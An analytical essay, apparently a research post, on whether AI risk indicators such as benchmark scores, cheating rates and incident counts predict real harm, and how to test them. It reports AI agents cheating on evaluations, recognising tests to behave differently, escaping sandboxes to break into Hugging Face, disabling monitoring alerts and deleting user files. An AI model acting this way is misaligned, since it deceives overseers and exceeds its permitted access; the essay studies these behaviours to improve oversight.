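The main reply is that a bad indicator can falsely reassure people. Suppose a developer releases 100 models, two of which are dangerous, and a test flags 20 models, including one of the dangerous two. If the developer had no safeguards before and adds them to the flagged models, the test makes people safer. But if all 100 models had safeguards and the developer removes them from the 80 that passed, one of the dangerous models loses its safeguards.

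This worry is realistic because several of these measurements can come out too low. A monitor may miss cheating, testers may fail to bring out an ability the model has, and a test of only narrow tasks may miss a danger that arises elsewhere. Developers also have a reason to prefer tests their models pass, since crossing a threshold can delay a release.

Acting on false alarms also causes problems, and it may lead people to stop taking later alarms seriously. But a developer can see these problems and change the threshold, whereas false reassurance might stay hidden until the disaster. A developer should therefore need much stronger evidence to remove a safeguard because of a low score than to add one because of a high score.

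## Do AI risk indicators say more than capability and usage already do?

More capable AI models can do more damage, and heavier use gives them more chances to do it. A risk indicator therefore adds value only if it improves on a forecast made from capability and usage alone. In a similar test, VPIN did not improve a forecast that already included trading volume and volatility.

### How much do safety scores overlap with capability?

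In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared 26 chat models on tests of safety and tests of general ability. The title is their word for presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

They combined twelve capability tests, on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, into one capability score per model, using the weighting that best separated the models. This score accounted for 71 percent of the variation in the twelve tests. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and measured how closely the rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means that two rankings are identical, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. On every safety test, a higher score means a safer model.

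| What the safety test measures | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Coping with deliberately tricky text | ANLI | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Answering hard science questions, used in research on supervising AI | GPQA | 0.78 |
| Knowing how likely its answers are to be right | Calibration error | 0.20 |
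| Avoiding social bias | Three tests | −0.37 to 0.33 |
| Resisting attempts to get around its safeguards | Three attacks | −0.43 to −0.28 |
| Behaving ethically in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | WMDP | −0.88 to −0.81 |

The capability tests correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average. The tests in the first five rows therefore overlap with capability at least as much as capability tests usually overlap with each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of safety benchmarks largely track capability.

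They consider the weapons tests safe from safetywashing because more capable models get worse scores. A strong negative correlation still makes an early-warning indicator as redundant as a strong positive one would, since anyone who knows how capable the models are can already guess most of their ranking by weapons knowledge. The test may measure a real danger, but it adds information mainly when a model departs from the trend, for example because its developer removed the dangerous knowledge.

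A low correlation with capability doesn't prove that a test is good either, since random numbers would have a correlation of about zero. The study also had no data on harm, so it could show that a test differs from capability but not that it predicts harm. The correlations are imprecise because the study covered only 26 models, many of them from the same few families. If the models were independent, a correlation of 0.4, the study's upper limit for "low", would have a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0 to 0.7.

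Those models are now old, but newer data from real use suggest that capability is a poor guide to some kinds of misbehaviour. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, report how often four successive OpenAI models broke various rules in ChatGPT conversations:

| Violations per 100,000 replies | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
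|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |

Both rates reversed direction twice, but they should have moved steadily in one direction if they depended mainly on capability. Some of this may have nothing to do with the models, because the rates often changed as much while one model was in use as they did between models. Still, the reversals suggest that an indicator could add information that capability doesn't provide.

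### Why incident counts can rise when the risk does not

Usage matters most for indicators that count incidents. The number of reports is a product of three things:

reports = uses × incidents per use × share of incidents reported

Suppose people give AI agents four times as many tasks in the second year as in the first, and a new law makes companies report more of what goes wrong:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
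|---|---|---|
| Agent tasks | 100 million | 400 million |
| Serious incidents per million tasks | 1 | 1 |
| Serious incidents | 100 | 400 |
| Share reported | 10% | 30% |
| Reports | 10 | 120 |
| Reports per million tasks | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Reports have risen twelvefold, although each task is as risky as before. Dividing by the number of tasks removes the effect of usage but leaves a threefold rise, which somebody could easily mistake for agents becoming more dangerous. Also dividing by the share of incidents reported removes that rise and gives one incident per million tasks in both years.

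The share of incidents reported is usually unknown, but two separate lists of incidents can give an estimate. If a company logged 60 incidents and outside researchers found 40, of which 30 were also in the company's log, the company caught about 75 percent of incidents and the true total is about 80. The estimated total will be too low if some incidents are so conspicuous that both groups find them.

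The fourfold rise in actual incidents still matters to the people they harm. But a forecast based on usage alone would have predicted it.

OpenAI's disclosures in 2026 show how much reporting can change. In September, outside researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents had left about 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that the company soon disclosed six more incidents, the first under that framework. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that it was also introducing a new internal process for staff to report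 safety issues.

By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, notes that the company did not discover or disclose two "critical" ones until months later. A graph of incidents by disclosure date would therefore show a surge in the autumn. Plotting them by the date they occurred would move the peak to late spring, but the most recent months would show fewer incidents partly because OpenAI had not yet discovered or disclosed them.

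The count also depends on the definition of a single incident. The 17,000 wiki posts were one episode. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, combines reports from multiple developers. The entry also leaves out any deletion that no journalist writes about.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

Incident reports come after the harm. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gives developers a way to estimate, before release, whether a response too rare to appear in testing will occur once people have sent the model millions of requests.

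Some researchers measure the probability that a test question will produce a harmful answer, rather than recording only whether it did. If a model refuses a question 999 times in 1,000, that probability is 0.001. Much of the risk comes from the few most dangerous questions, and the worst of a million questions will probably be worse than the worst of a thousand. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods, describes how the worst case grows with sample size.

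Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Among the highest scores, the theory suggests an approximately straight line:

log(share of questions scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of questions. Suppose the line puts the worst question in 100 at a probability of 10⁻⁴ and the worst in 1,000 at 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3, and it shrinks by another quarter with each tenfold increase in questions. The worst question in 10,000 then has an exponent of 2.25, or a probability of 0.6 percent, and the worst in 100,000 has an exponent of 1.69, or 2 percent. A developer whose worst question in a test of 1,000 worked 0.1 percent of the time should therefore expect users who ask 100,000 questions to find one that works 2 percent of the time.

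To test the method, Jones and colleagues had an AI model write large numbers of questions asking for instructions to make dangerous substances. They made forecasts from sets of 100 to 1,000 questions and checked them on much larger sets. They also tried a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores, not just the highest. The table converts their average errors into factors, so 10 means that a typical forecast was ten times too high or too low:

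| Quantity forecast | Extreme-value method | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm from the worst question | 50 | 250 |
| Share of questions above a danger threshold | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer (from 1,000 test questions) | 20 | 300 |

Although the average error for the worst question was a factor of 50, 72 percent of the forecasts for it were within a factor of 10, so a minority of very large misses must account for much of the average. The extreme-value method also underestimated the danger less often, in 34 percent of cases compared with 72 percent.

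On multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere, the method had an average error of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. Developers most need a forecast when no test case has made the bad choice more likely than not, but the advantage was smaller there, with errors of 14 points against 18.

This is real forecasting, because Jones and colleagues scored the predictions on questions they had not used to make them. The forecast includes usage and still adds information beyond it, since two models with the same average risk can have very different worst cases. But the simulated deployments had at most 500,000 questions, whereas real models receive billions, and the questions came from the same source as the test. The study also did not cover how real attackers change their approach when one fails.

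### Checking forecasts against real use

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release. They took real conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then counted how often the replies fell into each of 20 categories of misbehaviour. After the release, they checked the forecasts by having the same grader count misbehaviour in real conversations with the new model.

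For GPT-5.4, the team registered its hypotheses and scoring rule beforehand and fixed its forecasts before any member saw the outcomes. The test was not quite prospective, because the team improved the simulation and revised the forecasts after the release.

They compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual tests, which reuse prompts that caused trouble in the past. Over three releases, 13 rates of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of these cases, and the usual tests did so in 7. Counting only large changes slightly overstates the simulation's advantage, since nobody knows in advance which rates will change that much. Across all 27 cases, the simulation was right in 20 and the usual tests in 16. Only four of the 13 large changes came from the GPT-5.4 forecast, and the rest came from looking back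 at earlier releases.

A simpler forecast is that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. The simulation was more accurate than this forecast in 11 of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, but its average score was no better. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, so it may be useful for spotting large changes. However, it greatly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual figure was 35.2.

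The method is also unsuited to the rarest failures. If a disaster happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of including such a disaster.

OpenAI has continued to publish such forecasts but has not always been able to check them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on those models, the company could not fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with real use because it had changed the simulation too much. Running the old simulation alongside the new one would have allowed a fair comparison.

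### When models recognise the test

A safety score can improve because the model has learned to tell tests from real use. Williams and colleagues used a separate copy of GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as tests or real use. It labeled at least 98.9 percent of the conversations in every group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4 percent of real conversations. The tests were often identifiable from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

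A model may be able to identify a test when asked without thinking about it unprompted. In two groups of alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as scheming and cheating, GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly that it was being tested in 1.2 percent of cases in one group and 26.8 percent in the other, compared with 0.018 percent in real use. METR (2026) also observed a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning about the test environment, but gave no rate.

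Suppose a model cheats on 10 percent of tasks when it does not suspect a test and on 1 percent when it does. If it suspects half of the tests, its measured cheating rate is 5.5 percent. If the next version suspects 90 percent of them, the rate falls to 1.9 percent, even though both versions behave the same in real use. Suspicion does not always change behaviour, so the true effect could be much smaller, but evaluators cannot tell its size from the score alone.

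This makes a falling score hard to interpret, because a fall can be bad news as well as a rise. METR found that Sol cheated openly and concealed misbehaviour, and was reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported such problems. But METR said it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer of them, because the models might have learned to avoid detection.

Cheating can also distort the measurement of capability. Sol's 50 percent time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted its cheating attempts as failures, and more than 270 hours when METR counted them as successes. So even the capability score we would compare indicators against may depend on the behaviour we want to predict.

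### Training to the test

Developers can also improve a score by training on cases like those in the test. An Anthropic test put models in fictional dilemmas, including some where they could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that training directly on similar cases improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits. The score may have been a reasonable sign of how the model would behave elsewhere before this training, but afterwards it mostly showed that the model had learned to handle that kind of dilemma.

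Training can carry over to other situations. Kutasov and colleagues had better results when they trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, a task that looked quite different from the test. OpenAI reports in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that improving a model's results on tests derived from real incidents led to safer behaviour in use, but it gives no figures. A developer can check whether training has carried over by keeping some tests out of training.

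### Did any indicator single out the models in the 2026 incidents?

The most serious incident that OpenAI disclosed in 2026 took place in July. During tests of hacking ability, its agents escaped their isolated computers and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board. Many were looking for ways to cheat on the test.

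We can look back and ask which of the models involved in this and two other episodes had given a public warning:

| Episode | Model | Risk indicator published beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in, main role | An internal research model | None, because the model was not public |
| Hugging Face break-in, smaller role | GPT-5.6 Sol | Highest cheating rate METR had detected in a public model with its standard agent software |
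| Deletion of users' files, reported by 12 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | More likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended, but about as good at avoiding overwriting their data |
| Escape from an isolated test computer, disclosed on 20 July | An internal model for very long tasks | None, because the model was not public |

METR's report on Sol is the best case for an indicator. METR published it on 26 June, about two weeks before the break-in, and it described cheating similar to what followed. For example, Sol had extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer to a task. In July, Sol agents reproduced one of the exploits against Hugging Face and copied some of its private test data into a public data set.

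But METR did not predict a break-in, and it gave no threshold or forecast period. Having the highest cheating rate is weak evidence by itself, because some model always does. Sol was also OpenAI's newest and most capable public model, so anyone choosing by recency and capability would have picked it too. This one case therefore cannot show that the cheating rate added any predictive information beyond capability.

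The evidence on deleted files is mixed. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* quotes OpenAI's warning that Sol could be "overly persistent in pursuit of user goals", which was a fair description of the problem. But Sol scored level with GPT-5.5 on the test closest to the actual harm, which measured whether a model could finish a task without overwriting the user's data. Nobody has published the number of deletions per task for both models, so we do not know which indicator was right.

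The larger problem is that the model mainly responsible for the break-in had no public readings. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model as a prototype OpenAI did not intend to release. An indicator that covers only released models would have missed it, however good the tests were.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that cheating and unauthorised communication between agents rose during a training run that contributed to the prototype. This is weak evidence of a useful warning, because OpenAI graphed the rise after the incident, with monitors it had adjusted "using the hindsight of our investigation". OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That would have been enough time to stop the agents, but OpenAI does not say how many false alarms the monitoring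 would have raised.

One warning was visible before the break-in. In late May, more than six weeks earlier, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. But the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant the messages were. In this case, the company needed a better way to pass on a warning it already had more than it needed a new indicator.

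The conditions of the test may have mattered as much as the model. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's normal software and instructions could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. UK AISI describes a similar case in which a model was given a test that was accidentally impossible. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems. An indicator that gives each model a single score would not capture this difference between settings.

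The public record has other gaps. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked outside investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, although agents had begun using the message board in May. The investigators spent six days at the company, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). A later disclosure, covered in TechSpot's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety guardrails* (2026), identifies GPT Sol 6.1 as the model that switched off automatic alerts in one case, but to judge an indicator we would also need its earlier readings for that model and for comparable models that caused no trouble.

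That missing comparison is the main obstacle. These episodes all come from one company, and we chose them because something had gone wrong. To calculate an indicator's precision, we would need to know how many models with high cheating rates caused no serious incident. Calculating its hit rate would require a complete list of incidents, including those that other developers have not disclosed.

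## What would a fair test of an AI risk indicator look like?

Cawley's main prediction about models that cheat on low-stakes tasks could be made testable. For example, it could be that if a model cheats in more than 20 percent of test runs before release, its agents will take a serious unauthorised action within 90 days of release.

Current rules do not require a test like this. The EU's code of practice for AI developers, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, says test results should be a suitable proxy for behaviour outside the test. But it suggests developers can show this by documenting how the test differs from real use. Comparing the results with what the models later did would give much better evidence.

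### Writing down the claim

The unit of analysis is a model release. California's main law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires developers to publish a report whenever they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Using those reports as the list of releases would stop anyone from leaving out inconvenient models.

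**The event** needs a definition that does not depend on guessing the agent's intent. For this test, an event happens when an agent built on the model, without permission, enters another organisation's computer system, causes at least $100,000 of damage, or disables software that monitors it. Failed attempts go on a separate list of near misses. If agents built on two models take part in the same break-in, both releases have an event, but the analysis treats the two events as one episode.

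**The adjudicators** are three outsiders who read the evidence about each incident without seeing the model's name or cheating rate. California may soon have suitable candidates. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes two recently signed laws. One sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and the other creates a state registry of AI auditors.

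**The indicator** could be Gray Swan's cheating test, whose questions the company keeps private so that they stay out of training data. According to Faisal, the test covers 11 environments and runs each variant five times. Gray Swan tests models as they come out. Developers would have to give it earlier access so that it could deposit each score with a third party before the release.

The agent software and the program that detects cheating also have to stay the same. UK AISI revised its detection program several times to reduce false positives, which is good practice, but a better detector can change a model's score even if the model's behavior hasn't changed.

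The 20 percent threshold is only an illustration. According to The Decoder, every frontier model that UK AISI tested tried to cheat on its cybersecurity evaluations, so an alarm triggered by any attempt to cheat would always be on.

The benchmark forecasts events from the model's capability, its expected number of agent tasks, and the share of those tasks that agents can complete without human approval. Developers have to estimate the last two before release, because the actual figures are only known afterward. Testers set the benchmark's threshold so that it produces as many alarms as the cheating rate does.

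**The score** compares the number of events that only the cheating rate predicted with the number that only the benchmark predicted. The organisers also publish the full two-by-two table of alarms and events. A separate analysis measures how much the cheating rate adds to the benchmark, because an indicator can perform worse than the benchmark on its own and still add information.

**The register** lists every indicator that anyone tries on these releases. Gray Swan's tracker has 17 benchmarks. If all 17 were useless and independent, there would be a 58 percent chance that at least one passed a test at the 5 percent level.

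### How often would the alarm be right?

Suppose developers release 40 models a year and 5 percent of them have an event. If the cheating rate has a hit rate of 80 percent and a false alarm rate of 10 percent, an average year looks like this:

| | Event within 90 days | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating rate above 20% | 1.6 | 3.8 | 5.4 |
| Cheating rate of 20% or less | 0.4 | 34.2 | 34.6 |
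| Total | 2 | 38 | 40 |

About 30 percent of the alarms are followed by an event, which is enough to justify any precaution that costs less than 30 percent of the loss it would prevent. A release without an alarm still has a 1.2 percent chance of an event.

These results depend heavily on how serious an incident must be to count as an event. The California governor's office refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. If a broader definition meant that 20 percent of releases had an event, 67 percent of alarms would be correct at the same hit and false alarm rates.

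### How many years would the test take?

Showing that the indicator beats chance would take only about three years, enough time for six events at two a year. Its alarms cover 13.5 percent of releases, so an indicator that raised as many alarms at random would have only a 3.6 percent chance of catching three or more of the six events. An indicator with an 80 percent hit rate would almost always catch at least three.

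But if the researchers had tried all 17 of Gray Swan's benchmarks, the simple correction for multiple tries would require five hits in six. Even an indicator with an 80 percent hit rate has only a 66 percent chance of reaching that number.

After three years, we would also know little about how good the indicator was. If it had predicted five of six events, a 95 percent confidence interval for its hit rate would run from 36 to almost 100 percent.

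Showing that the cheating rate beats the benchmark takes much longer. Suppose the cheating rate catches 80 percent of events and the benchmark catches 60 percent, independently of each other. Then only the cheating rate catches 32 percent of events, and only the benchmark catches 12 percent. We would need about 68 events for a four in five chance of showing that the cheating rate is better. If the cheating rate caught every event that the benchmark caught, plus another 20 percent of all events, we would need about 25.

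Pooling releases across developers saves a great deal of time. The table compares a pooled test with one that covers a single developer with five releases a year:

| What the test has to show | Events needed | Pooled test | One developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better than chance | 6 | 3 years | 24 years |
| Better than the benchmark, catching everything it catches | 25 | 12.5 years | 100 years |
| Better than the benchmark, with unrelated misses | 68 | 34 years | 272 years |

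The broader definition of an event would give eight events a year instead of two, which would cut the 34 years to 8.5.

Pooling releases from different developers can also create a misleading pattern. Faisal reports that the seven models with the lowest cheating rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Mission Local, both companies, along with Meta, have disclosed that their agents entered outside systems without permission. If OpenAI and Anthropic have more users or disclose more of their failures, comparing companies could make cheating look like a sign of safety. A fair test would therefore also check whether the cheating rate separates safer from riskier releases by the same developer.

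### Related models count for less

A developer may release several versions of one model within months, and they are likely to share both habits and flaws. Suppose releases come in families of four with the same alarm status, and the outcomes within a family have a correlation of 0.5. By a standard formula, each family provides as much information as

4 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 1.6 independent releases

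The pooled test would then take 2.5 times as long, or about 7.5 years to beat chance and 85 years to beat the benchmark with unrelated misses.

No current model will matter in 85 years, and the relationship between cheating and harm may change within three. UK AISI warns that cheating could have worse consequences as models become more capable, even if the rate stays the same, because models may find methods that are more harmful and harder to detect. A 20 percent cheating rate could therefore be a minor problem in one generation of models and a serious one in the next.

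The test would be slow to reveal such a change. If the hit rate fell from 80 to 40 percent in the fourth year, the expected number of missed events that year would rise from 0.4 to 1.2, and a rise that small could easily be bad luck. The organisers should publish results every year, with separate figures for each generation, though each of these figures will be very uncertain.

### Who looks for the incidents?

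Developers hold most of the records of what their agents did, and they can limit what outsiders examine. According to Mission Local, the investigators of OpenAI's Hugging Face break-in agreed not to assess how effective the company's safeguards were or how well it had investigated the incident.

Even an honest developer can distort the test by watching flagged models more closely. Suppose flagged and unflagged models are equally dangerous, but developers find 90 percent of the incidents involving flagged models and 45 percent of those involving unflagged models. The flagged models will appear twice as dangerous. To avoid this, outside auditors could search a random sample of the same number of agent logs from every release, without knowing which models were flagged.

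### What if the alarm delays the release?

OpenAI has already acted on a different kind of alarm. Fortune (2026) reports that the company paused some internal work on its then-upcoming model Astra after the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks reached a critical threshold.

Responding well to the indicator's warnings would make it look less accurate, just as grid operators make alarms look false when they act on them and prevent blackouts. If developers fixed every flagged model before release and prevented three quarters of the events that would have followed, the indicator's precision would fall from 30 to 7 percent.

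The third party could keep the scores secret until the 90 days were over, but this would be hard to defend if a model looked very dangerous. A compromise is to tell the developer immediately if the cheating rate is above 50 percent and to keep lower scores sealed. The main test would then cover only the models with sealed scores. If a developer changes a flagged model, the new version gets a new test and a separate entry, and the original stays on record as an alarm that the developer acted on.

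A 90-day window that starts at release also excludes incidents during development. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that developers may use their most capable models internally, with fewer safeguards, before releasing them. One of the two models in the Hugging Face break-in was unreleased. Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents built on the two companies' models took unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation. A second version of the test should therefore start the 90 days when a developer first uses a model extensively internally.

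### Would incident-reporting laws supply the data?

California, New York, Illinois and the EU all have rules for reporting serious AI incidents:

| | In force from | Usual deadline | Does an incident have to cause harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 1 January 2026 | 15 days | Yes, in three of four categories |
| New York | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Yes, in three of four categories |
| Illinois | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Yes, in three of four categories |
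| EU | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident | The code lists serious cybersecurity breaches separately from injury and damage |

The New York dates and deadline come from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois start date comes from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and the Illinois deadline comes from Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The EU dates come from the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

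Arnold and Llerena explain that the three states define a "critical safety incident" identically, using four categories. Three require actual harm, such as an injury, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

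The Hugging Face break-in is the kind of event our test needs, but a state emergency official told lawmakers in August 2026 that it "did not meet the threshold" for reporting in California. A test that relied on state reports could therefore record no events in a year with several break-ins, and all the indicator's alarms would look false.

Outsiders could not match California's reports to models, because the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, but it will be anonymised (CalMatters, 2025). New York's reports must include only a date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use, according to IRMI. A developer could provide all four without disclosing the model's cheating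 rate or how widely people used the model.

It is also hard to know whether the reports are complete. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticises the California law for having no systematic way to verify compliance. Illinois will require independent audits, but only from 2028.

The EU's code is more promising. It gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, if they know or reasonably suspect that their model was involved. They have to update their reports on unresolved cases at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving them. Reports also include relevant data on near misses. However, the code is voluntary, and Latham & Watkins say it leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents open. The EU's enforcement unit had only 36 people when its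 enforcement powers began, according to The Next Web.

Regulators could do the matching themselves. Gray Swan could send them its sealed scores, and they could publish only the number of releases in each cell of the table. Developers' names and trade secrets would stay confidential. New York and Illinois could begin collecting reports for this in 2027, but they would first have to broaden their definition of an incident. In November 2026, the governor's office proposed expanding incident reporting in California. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that the state must make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

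Until the laws change, the test would depend on developers agreeing to open their logs to auditors. Developers that volunteer may be more careful, so the results might not apply to the rest.

### Do small incidents tell us about a catastrophe?

Even if the cheating rate passed this test, it would have predicted break-ins and lost data, not a disaster that kills thousands of people.

There is a good argument that the result would still matter. The Hugging Face break-in grew out of attempts to cheat on a test. An AI system that caused a catastrophe by escaping human control would probably also have to ignore limits, gain access to outside systems and avoid detection. Small incidents show how often agents already do these things. If better training made agents ten times less likely to ignore limits, and the later steps stayed equally likely, the risk of this kind of catastrophe would also fall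 tenfold, and we could learn that without waiting for one to happen.

The counterargument is that the later steps toward a catastrophe may become more likely even as cheating becomes rarer. A more capable model could cheat less often but be much better at avoiding detection when it did. A model that expected people to catch small violations might even behave well until it had a chance to commit a much larger one, in which case the most dangerous model could have one of the lowest cheating rates. A catastrophe could also happen without any cheating, for example if a terrorist asked for help with a biological weapon and the model did as it was asked.

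Estimates of the chance of a catastrophe based on small incidents are very imprecise. Suppose there are 100 incidents a year that cost at least $100,000, and ten of them cost at least $1 million. If incidents become ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in cost, we should expect one of at least $1 billion every 100 years. But with only ten incidents above $1 million, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share reaching that size is about 5 to 18 percent. Applying the two ends of that interval to each tenfold step from $100,000 gives a billion-dollar incident anywhere from every 10 years to every 1,700 years. Even this range holds only if the same pattern continues to sizes nobody has observed.

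Success in predicting small incidents would therefore be good evidence that an indicator can predict similar, somewhat larger accidents, but weak evidence that it can predict a catastrophe. A failure to predict them might be more informative. If a high cheating rate did not predict even small break-ins, where the connection should be most direct, there would be little reason to trust it as a warning of a much larger loss of control.

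### A checklist for published AI indicators

- What exactly should happen after a high score, and by when?
- Did the developers or testers fix the score, threshold and detection software before the outcome was known?
- How many models had a high score and caused no serious incident?
- Does the score predict better than capability, expected use and autonomy do?
- How many other indicators did people try on the same models?
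- Did anyone independent search for incidents equally hard in high-scoring and low-scoring models?
- Did a high score change the model, its safeguards or its release date?
- How large were the incidents it predicted, compared with the disaster it is supposed to give warning of?
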